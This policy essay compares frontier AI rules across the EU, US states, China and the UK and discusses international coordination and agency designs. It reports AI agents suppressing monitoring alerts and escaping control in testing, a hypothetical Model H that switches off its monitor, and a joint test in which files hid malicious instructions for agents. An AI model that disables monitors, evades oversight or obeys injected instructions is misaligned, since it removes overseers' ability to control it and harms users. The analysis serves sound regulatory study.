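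Sacks's charge is therefore more a reason to examine the details of an approval system than to reject approval. A review that costs $20 million is a minor expense for a company that spends billions on training, but it could put a smaller one out of business. Limiting the rules to companies near the frontier spares small firms only until they become serious competitors, which is when the leaders would most like to see them delayed. Fees in proportion to revenue and a firm deadline for decisions would reduce the leaders' advantage. The authority should also choose the tests itself, because the companies with the most expertise are the ones it would be judging.

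## What national and regional law requires in late 2026

No authority in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom has the power to hold back a frontier model until it passes a test, as Amodei proposes. China's internet regulator comes closest, because companies there must register a chatbot before offering it to the public. Elsewhere, developers mostly have to test their own models, publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

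On 6 December 2026 the main rules were at different stages:

- **In force:** the EU's duties for general-purpose models, California's SB 53 and China's registration rules.
- **Adopted but not yet applicable:** New York's RAISE Act, which starts on 1 January 2027, and the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which start in December 2027.
- **Only proposed or promised:** an American federal law on frontier models, and a British one.

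### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. If a software firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's language model, the model's developer must follow the rules for general-purpose models, and the software firm must follow those for high-risk systems, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use.

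Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, the European procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, providers assess most systems for listed uses themselves, without an outside body. A recruitment tool therefore needs no independent check under EU law, though New York City has required one for similar software since 2023.

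Biometric systems are the main exception. Providers may assess these systems themselves only if they have fully applied European technical standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise, a notified body must examine the provider's quality system and technical documents. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority carries out this examination instead. For AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, the provider follows the product's existing procedure and adds the AI requirements to it.

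A substantial change after sale requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial.

The standards and many of the national authorities that should apply the rules are behind schedule. The European Union cited both delays when it postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, in a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. If the standards for biometric systems are still missing in December 2027, and the Commission has issued no substitute, every new biometric system will need assessment by a notified body, and there may not be enough of these bodies.

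The omnibus also stops some companies from choosing their own assessor. This rule applies when one company develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it, and the law requires an outside assessment. The Commission will then assign the assessment to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. The company still pays, but it cannot pick a lenient assessor, as companies could under the old system in Gujarat. The change will mainly affect biometric systems, because it leaves out medical devices and most other regulated products.

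One part of the omnibus already makes safety a condition of release. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not put a system on the EU market if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless they have reasonable safeguards to prevent it. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. No authority checks the safeguards before release, so a company finds out whether they were adequate only if someone challenges them.

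### The EU's rules for frontier models

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models trained with fewer. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.

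*Article 55* requires these providers to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its hardware against attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The article does not require them to hire an outside evaluator or wait for anyone's consent.

A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, unless a model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is important because evaluators are in short supply. Signatories also accept fixed deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for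 a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

A company can refuse to sign a code, as Meta did in 2025, but must then show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The omnibus states that such codes do not create a legal presumption of compliance, even for companies that sign.

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to fully enforce the duties for models only since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the Office can evaluate a model when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts for this and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Under *Article 93*, it can then request safeguards if the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, or ask the provider to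 restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million. These powers are for correcting problems, and a company does not have to wait for the Office to examine a model before releasing it.

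The Act is harder to apply to models used only inside the company that developed them. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as being on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the Act seems to apply to frontier models that a company keeps for its own staff.

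The Act's definitions limit how far this goes. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, "putting into service" for a company's own use means use in the Union. The Act may therefore cover a model that engineers use in Paris, but it probably would not cover the same model if only engineers in San Francisco used it. Most frontier developers do most of their research outside the EU.

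### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue count as "large" and have the most duties.

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main requirements of SB 53. Developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new frontier model available to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The assessments concern risks from a company's internal use of its models, which makes SB 53 one of the few laws to address internal deployment directly.

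Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law defines incidents narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model to evade its developer's monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI could therefore argue that it did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

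The law does not require an audit. A developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but it may lawfully use none. It must also follow its own published framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

Capable models can fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's 2026 models suggests. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ covers more of them.

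New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It has no such ban and closely follows SB 53, with the same compute and revenue thresholds.

Some differences remain, including a 72-hour deadline for developers to report an incident. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original bill. The most important difference may be the role of the state's Department of Financial Services, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as having broad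 powers to write and enforce detailed rules. Supervising banks has given the department experience in examining companies that are reluctant to share their records, but not in testing AI models.

### The federal government

On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act stand unless Congress or a court overrides them. Supporters of a single federal rule reasonably argue that fifty different laws would be costly to follow. But pre-emption without a federal law on frontier models would remove the modest duties in both state laws without replacing them.

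The White House has so far preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI. Each company promised to adopt internal controls and to have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they work, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). A committee of each company's board will review the auditor's reports.

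The accord goes further than either state law on audits in its text but not in practice. The company designs the controls, hires the auditor and receives the report. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and plans to appoint about ten people to oversee it. The text leaves open that Congress or regulators may turn these steps into law "over time".

### Using older laws

A company that breaks a voluntary safety promise can face legal consequences, because it may have deceived its customers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long had the power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had demanded documents from both companies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A subpoena is an order to provide evidence and does not mean the agency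 has found a violation.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, which would violate a general law against unfair competition. It also argues that the way OpenAI develops and tests models is a public nuisance, which means conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

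OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The company points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July. The court has not yet ruled.

The penalties could be small. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, though it might instead count each misled customer as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations, and it is asking for a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. Such an order could cover internal testing, which SB 53 barely regulates.

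Lawsuits of this kind are an imperfect substitute for regulation because they usually come after the damage, and judges have to decide technical questions without a technical standard. They may also discourage openness. Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, so a company that published less would have given the state less evidence. New York's employers hid unfavourable bias audits for a similar reason. But the state also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too few incidents, which gives other companies a reason to report theirs.

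### China and the United Kingdom

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots. Before launch, providers must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had done so.

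The provider can carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. Under the technical standard, reviewers put at least 1,000 questions to the model and judge whether at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. Officials then review the file and can test the service themselves, which in effect makes this a system of prior approval.

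Officials designed the system mainly to control what a chatbot tells the public. The listed risks include banned political content, discrimination and privacy violations. A model could pass without anyone testing whether it would try to escape human control. The Measures also exempt research and internal use, and it is unclear how far they apply to a company that only publishes a model's weights for download. China's system shows that a state can make hundreds of services wait for registration, but it provides little evidence on whether prior approval prevents catastrophes.

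The United Kingdom has technical expertise but no licensing law. AISI tests frontier models before and after release, and had examined more than 30 by late 2025. It found, for example, that Mythos 5 used fake accounts. Developers can refuse access and do not have to act on the results. The British government said in 2024 that it would legislate for the most powerful models, but for now existing regulators apply general law on matters such as data protection.

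Voluntary access lets AISI change its tests as quickly as the models change, and companies may be franker with testers who cannot fine them. But access depends on companies' goodwill, and a company has the most reason to refuse when it expects a bad result.

### The rules side by side

| Rules | Trigger | Duty before release | Outside audit | Incident deadline | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
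| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Listed uses and regulated products | Conformity assessment | Some biometric systems and products | Up to 15 days, less for the gravest | Fines, withdrawal |
| EU, models with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Evaluate, reduce risks, notify the Commission | Only under the voluntary Code, with exceptions | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, withdrawal |
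| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Publish a framework and a report | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | Publish and follow a framework | No | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Signature | Internal controls | Yes, by promise | None reported | None |
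| China | Public services that can shape opinion | Security assessment and registration | Optional, but officials review | Hours, under general cybersecurity rules | Fines, suspension |
| United Kingdom | Developer's agreement | None specific to frontier models | Voluntary tests by AISI | None specific to frontier models | None specific to frontier models |

### One model under each set of rules

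A hypothetical Californian company with $20 billion in yearly revenue starts training Model H in January 2027, using 3 × 10²⁶ operations over 90 days. Staff begin using the model in April, and the company plans to release it in June. In May, the company's testers find that Model H can break into well-defended networks without help and sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. The managers still want to release the model.

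At a steady pace, training passes the EU's threshold on day 3 and the US threshold on day 30. If the company plans to sell Model H in Europe, it must notify the Commission by about day 17 at the latest. The notice gives the AI Office time to prepare questions but no right to halt the training. No American authority has a specific power to halt it either.

California's rules matter most while the model is in internal use. The company must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks it has assessed, and follow its own framework. If the company promised in that framework to run no model without working monitoring, it has broken the promise, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. If the framework is vague, there may be no violation. The Office of Emergency Services cannot order the company to switch off Model H. The attorney general would have to persuade a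 judge to order that under general law, as the state is now trying to do with OpenAI.

The company must also decide whether the model's interference with monitoring is a reportable incident. It might be if the interference happened during ordinary work and clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe. New York would require a report within 72 hours and California within 15 days. Both states would depend on the company to recognise the incident and describe it honestly.

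In June the company can release Model H in the United States once it has published the required reports. The reports would have to summarise its risk assessment, so outsiders might learn of the danger on the day of release. Under the White House accord, an external auditor would also give an opinion, which the board could disregard.

The AI Office has the best legal means of stopping the release in Europe. If it has followed the case since January, it can demand access, appoint experts and find a serious systemic risk. It could then request safeguards or a restriction, and could fine the company $600 million if it refused. But this process might take months, and the company needs only a day to release the model. The company could also avoid the conflict by not launching in Europe, but Europeans would still face attacks by people using Model H elsewhere.

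AISI could test the model in May if the company invited it. Its findings might persuade the managers to wait, and British ministers could apply pressure, but the ministers have no licence they could refuse the company. In China, the CAC could keep Model H from the public indefinitely by refusing registration, but that would matter little to a company with no plans to launch there.

If the company publishes the model's weights in June, the AI Office could make it remove them from its website, and an American judge might do the same. Neither could retrieve the copies that people had already downloaded. In this example, only the company's managers can reliably stop Model H before release.

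### What the authorities are able to do

Technical expertise and legal power mostly belong to different institutions. AISI has specialists who can find dangerous behaviour in a model but cannot compel a company to fix it. California's attorney general can take a company to court but relies heavily on evidence from others. For example, the complaint's figure of about 700 agents matches the one METR established from OpenAI's records. The EU has tried to combine expertise and legal power in the AI Office, and the omnibus promises the Office "adequate resources". That promise is weak evidence of capacity, since the same regulation postponed the high-risk rules partly because national authorities were not ready.

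Regulators' right of access is strongest in the EU, where the Commission can request more than a company's documents. California and New York mostly receive what developers write about themselves. An official who reads only a company's summary is in the same position as METR's reviewers were in October. New York's Department of Financial Services could narrow this gap by requiring supporting evidence in its new rules, but the office that will write them is only starting work.

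Even the EU's powers weaken outside its territory. The AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, and the threat of losing that market gives the Commission influence over American and Chinese developers. The omnibus also lets the AI Office conduct on-site inspections when it supervises systems that companies build on their own models. Officials can enter premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, but only in the Union. If the training logs and the people who understand them are in California or Hangzhou, the Office has to request access remotely or rely on another government's help.

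## Why national rules might need international coordination

The AI Office can fine a Californian company that withholds its training logs, but it cannot send inspectors to collect them without US consent. Governments might coordinate their rules to close such gaps, or for reasons mostly unrelated to enforcement. The table separates four problems because a treaty would help much more with some than with others.

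| Problem | What would help | Is a treaty necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm crosses borders | Shared warnings, compensation, a way to stop a danger abroad | Not for warnings, but probably for the rest |
| Countries weaken their rules to compete | A penalty for countries with lax rules | Not if enough large markets pass matching trade laws |
| Companies repeat the same tests in each country | Common methods and acceptance of foreign results | No, an agreement between regulators is enough |
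| Countries use AI that they cannot test | Tools, training and published results | No |

AI can easily cause harm across borders. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that people can use a model from anywhere and that a biological weapon might do its damage far from where someone designed it. Suppose criminals use an American model to shut down hospitals in Kenya. An early warning would limit the damage, and to give one, governments only need to know whom to call and to describe incidents in the same terms. But the Kenyan government cannot order the American developer to do anything.

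Mia Mottley, the Prime Minister of Barbados, wants small countries to have more control. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Mottley agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wants governments to require a "kill switch" when they buy a foreign model, so that they can cut it off in an emergency. A contract could provide the switch without a treaty, if the seller were willing to agree to this for a small customer. But the switch would not stop an attacker who used the same model from another country. Compensation is harder, because a court in Barbados can award damages but the bank may need an American court to enforce the award.

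Repeated testing wastes money and, more importantly, evaluators' time. If ten countries each required a $20 million review, a company would pay $200 million to answer much the same questions, and all ten countries would compete for the same few experts.

Countries that cannot test models themselves can only partly rely on other countries' results. The UN's scientific panel on AI has found that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Kenya can therefore learn little from a reassuring test in English about how a model will respond in Kiswahili. It needs its own testers, and they need tools and access to the models. Other governments can help provide all of these without signing a treaty.

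### Competition as a two-country game

Competition between countries is the hardest of the four problems because each government has a reason to break any agreement. In a simple game that illustrates this, countries A and B each choose strict or lax rules for their AI companies. Each cell lists invented payoffs, A's first and B's second, and higher is better.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
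| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is lax** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is strict, A gets 3 from strict rules and 4 from lax ones, because its companies pull ahead. If B is lax, A gets 1 from strict rules and 2 from lax ones. A therefore does better with lax rules whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. A promise to regulate does not help, because either country can still gain 1 by breaking it. (Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.)

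Now suppose a strict country restricts a lax country's access to its market, which lowers the lax country's payoff from 4 to 2. The other payoffs stay the same.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A is lax** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

Mutual regulation is now stable, because a strict country that relaxed its rules alone would drop from 3 to 2. But mutual laxity is stable too, because a lax country that tightened its rules alone would drop from 2 to 1. The penalty can preserve good rules once both countries have them, but it does not lead two lax countries to adopt them.

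What A should do now depends on what it expects of B. If A thinks there is a chance *p* that B will be strict, its average payoffs are:

strict rules: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

lax rules: 2*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2

Strict rules are better only if *p* is more than one half, so two governments that both want regulation may wait for each other indefinitely.

One country can end the wait by adopting strict rules first. If A does so and B believes A will keep them, B gets 3 by adopting them too and only 2 by staying lax. A gets only 1 until B follows, so moving first is a good bet if B follows within a year but a poor one if B takes ten. Before the penalty, moving first would have been pointless, because B would have done best by staying lax and getting 4.

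The penalty must be greater than 1 to make strict rules the better choice for B, and not every country can impose one that large. If A's market is so small that losing access to it lowers B's payoff by only 0.5, B gets 3.5 from lax rules and 3 from strict ones. Norway could not impose a large enough penalty alone, but the EU might, and several smaller countries could together.

The penalty may also hurt the country that imposes it by cutting off its access to useful products. If this lowers A's payoff by another 1, A gets nothing while it waits for B, and strict rules are worth trying only if *p* is above two-thirds. B may also doubt that A will carry out the threat.

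It is unclear how well the game describes real governments. Trager and colleagues argue that states may loosen their rules to give their own companies an edge, but they present this as a likely danger and do not measure it. Amodei makes a version of the same argument when he worries that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first if democracies paused. But California passed SB 53 without waiting for other governments. A government that sees its own companies as the main danger to its people may prefer strict rules whatever its rivals do, in which case it faces no dilemma.

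### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues designed a scheme that would build the market penalty into trade law. In jurisdictional certification, an international body certifies countries' regulation, not individual companies. The scheme covers only civilian AI, because the authors expect agreements on military AI to take much longer. It would work as follows:

1. An International AI Organization writes minimum standards together with national regulators.
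2. Each country puts the standards into its own law and licenses its companies. The authors suggest separate licences for training and deploying frontier models, for the firms that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Data centres could not sell computing power to unlicensed firms.
3. The organization checks whether the country has adopted the standards and can enforce them. If so, it certifies the country.
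4. Member countries refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified countries, or that companies made with such AI. They may also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.
5. In a stronger version, a country has to write these trade restrictions into its own law before the organization will certify it.

The last step addresses doubt about whether A will carry out its threat. Members of an agreement often hope others will take on the burden of punishing a country that breaks it. Under the stronger version, every member's law already contains the punishment, and a government that wanted to avoid it would have to get the standards changed.

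The scheme also keeps foreign inspectors out of most laboratories, because companies deal only with their own country's regulator. A country that could not afford a regulator with the right skills could ask the organization to check its companies, but would still be responsible for punishing them.

Existing bodies already do something similar in aviation and shipping. National aviation authorities act on the results of audits by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's supervision falls short of ICAO's standards. The International Maritime Organization audits states against its shipping rules. It cannot punish anyone, but ports can detain or turn away ships from states that fail.

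The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, may be the most relevant model because it looks beyond the written law. Its assessors check whether a country's authorities achieve 11 practical outcomes, and it puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. The increase is good evidence that governments respond to this kind of pressure, but much weaker evidence that there is less money laundering, which they acknowledge is hard to measure.

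The scheme's most serious weakness is that the threat of a penalty could persuade a country with a small AI industry to join, but probably not the United States or China, whose membership matters most. If the United States stayed out, members would have to refuse products that depend on many of the world's best models, which might harm them more than it harmed the United States.

Rivalry between the major powers makes this worse. They have worked together to prevent plane crashes and the spread of nuclear weapons because they all want both, but they compete on AI, and each might use the organization to learn what the others' companies can do. Writing a good standard sometimes takes knowledge of the latest training methods, which a leading country wants to keep secret. Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing the International Atomic Energy Agency's precautions for intelligence reports, such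 as showing them to only a few staff, but they still expect governments to hold some information back.

If a large market left and stopped enforcing the trade rules, certification would be worth less to everyone else, and other countries might leave too. The authors think the exit of a few key markets could be enough to start such a chain of departures.

Customs officers would struggle to apply the import rule. They can see a ship, but a model can cross a border as a download, and nobody can tell by looking at a car whether an uncertified country's AI helped to design it. This matters for trade law as well. The World Trade Organization may ask whether a restriction is necessary, which depends on four things:

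- how important its aim is
- how much it contributes to that aim
- how far it restricts trade
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available

Trager and colleagues expect well-designed controls to pass this test. Public safety is an important aim, but a ban that anyone could evade with a download would contribute little to it.

Countries could set up the organization without a treaty and enforce its decisions through their own trade laws. A small group of them could begin without the rest.

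### Accepting another country's tests

Under mutual recognition, one country's authority accepts tests carried out by another country's testers. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical goods, runs a strict version. Its testing bodies review one another's work, and member countries may not demand that a manufacturer repeat a test. Few regulators would accept that ban without the reviews, which give them some assurance about other countries' tests.

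A government can recognize another country's measurement of a model or its decision about whether to allow it. France might accept a British finding that a model completed nine out of ten hacking exercises, but still keep the model off its market after Britain had allowed it. Accepting a measurement is much easier than accepting a decision, because the government can still decide for itself how much risk to tolerate. But both countries need the full record of the test and must agree on what counted as success.

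The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) does most of this work. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China is not a member, which limits what the network can do about competition between the two leading countries.

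The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when members agreed to change the name at a meeting in San Diego. Yoo (2025) reported in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* that some members had blocked a name change that summer. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The United Kingdom now coordinates the network. The American institute still takes part, and its parent agency, NIST (2026), states that it will use the network's discussions to advocate for US interests.

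Producing comparable results takes a lot of work, as the network's joint tests show. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third of these tests and lists nine participating members, which do not include the United States. One part, led by Singapore, examined whether two AI agents would leak private information or help with fraud. The testers used 158 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Two other models marked the results as a pass or a fail, and people then marked them as well. The exercise was mainly meant to improve the methods, so the scores mattered less.

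Pass rates depended heavily on how a pass was defined. In some tasks, a harmless request led the agent to a file that contained a hidden malicious instruction. An agent passed if it ignored the instruction, and failed if it obeyed it or refused the harmless request. Suppose an agent handles 70 of 100 such tasks properly, refuses 20 and obeys the malicious instruction in 10. Its pass rate under these rules is 70%, but a country that counted refusals as safe would report 90% from the same results.

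Singapore AISI's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages* reports that people who knew the languages being tested found errors in the automatic marking of earlier joint tests. This is a practical argument for including countries with small AI industries, because Kenya, for example, can supply language expertise that larger institutes lack.

In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guidance, which covers automated tests of language models. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes the guidance as help for outside evaluators and for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. The guidance is voluntary and does not require regulators to accept anyone's results. Members have also not agreed on how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and safeguards,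 rather than just the model.

The network could influence law most directly through the EU's AI Office, which is both a member and a regulator. The Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in the third exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). If the Office relied on the network's methods to judge models, developers everywhere would have a strong reason to use those methods too.

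### The Paris Declaration

The *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, which governments and companies signed in Paris on 9 November 2026, is the most detailed recent attempt to agree on these matters. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting, and his office published the text. Signatories made three main commitments.

The first is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would focus on loss of control and on misuse, particularly for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test methods and results.

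Under the second commitment, everyone involved in AI accepts responsibility according to their role. Signatories promise independent evaluation and "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. Policy makers recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to be able to shut models down, and to work on clear internal governance with independent oversight.

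The third covers shared information and early warning. Signatories call rapid alert systems essential, and policy makers promise confidential channels for employees to report serious risks without fear of retaliation.

The Government of the Netherlands lists these signatories:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
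- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Cohere, Domyn and Black Forest Labs.

Other counts differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported six countries and ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI of Japan. By 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions.

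The wording gives signatories wide discretion. Developers promised to support independent evaluation, but only in proportion to the risk and in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows little outside testing today could therefore continue to allow little. On serious incidents, signatories agreed only that a shared system might be worth exploring. "Strict compliance" refers to national standards, so it requires nothing in a country that has none. The French safety group CeSIA said the text lacks teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk.

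The declaration would still help with three of the four problems. The repository and the standard format would reduce repeated testing and help countries with few testers, and the warning system, if it is created, would help with harm that crosses borders. But none of the declaration's commitments addresses the fourth problem by giving a government a reason to regulate when its rivals do not.

Macron has since argued, in a video message to the Bridgetown summit, that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the declaration's principles. This is close to the penalty in the game, and the European market is large enough that losing access would hurt. France would probably need the rest of the EU to go along, because the AI Act already sets common rules for that market. A bigger difficulty is that a company such as Google could agree to the principles and change very little. A market penalty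 is useful only if it depends on what companies and countries do, which requires a standard that an auditor can check. Britain may offer a way to get one, since it wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

### The case for leaving rules to each country

Coordination takes time and effort, and many AI rules don't need it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thinks measures countries can take nationally should stay national. Schüür would keep international work for problems that cross borders, and gives monitoring AI incidents as an example. Under this principle, rules on recruitment software can stay local. New York City doesn't need to consult Japan before regulating how employers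 in the city screen applicants, and if its law works badly, most of the harm stays in New York.

Different rules also let governments learn from one another. From January, developers will have to report serious incidents much faster in New York than in California. After a year or two, governments should be able to see whether the shorter deadline brings faster warnings or only less detailed reports. A single international deadline would have prevented this comparison. But the states can compare results only if they count the same events as incidents, so even this argument for different rules supports some common definitions. The argument is also weak for catastrophes, because one country's failed experiment may harm others.

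A common standard may also end up only as strict as the least willing participant will accept. A text that both OpenAI and the British government would sign, such as the Paris Declaration, was unlikely to contain strict limits. Trager and colleagues want only a minimum, which countries could exceed. But a minimum can become a maximum in practice, because World Trade Organization rules favour international standards as the basis for technical requirements, and a country that wanted stricter ones might have to defend them.

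The worst case is that every country adopts the same wrong standard. California's compute threshold misses most of the models that Anthropic released this year, and if every country had copied it, such rules would not have covered those models anywhere. In 2023, Trager and colleagues suggested 10²⁴ operations as an example of a threshold and said that the number would need regular adjustment. It would now cover many models that are far from the frontier. One legislature can correct such a number fairly quickly, while an international body may need the consent of dozens of governments.

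Countries can avoid much of this danger if they agree on how to measure a model's abilities but set their own limits. A badly chosen limit would then mostly harm the country that set it. A faulty test would still mislead every country, so it would be sensible for at least two institutes to test the most dangerous abilities by different methods, even though some of their work would overlap.

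## What kind of agency: functions and legal forms

Countries that share test methods but set their own limits need very little international organisation. Many people who call for "a UN agency for AI" want much more than that, but they differ on what the agency should do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency (IAIA) whose auditors could eventually enter data centres to check that companies were following its standards. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) uses the same name for an agency that would gather evidence, support common standards, help governments build up their regulators, and give them a place to exchange information about the most serious risks. This agency would not license every model, and inspection is not among its listed tasks. A government might well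 be glad to join it but refuse to admit Belfield's auditors.

### Six possible functions

Two papers from 2023 sorted the proposals by what the new body would do. Lewis Ho and colleagues described four bodies: a commission to assess evidence, an organisation to set standards and perhaps check compliance, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. Nabil's *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* reproduces this scheme. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos found seven models in the literature, including emergency response. Together, the two 2023 papers cover six distinct functions.

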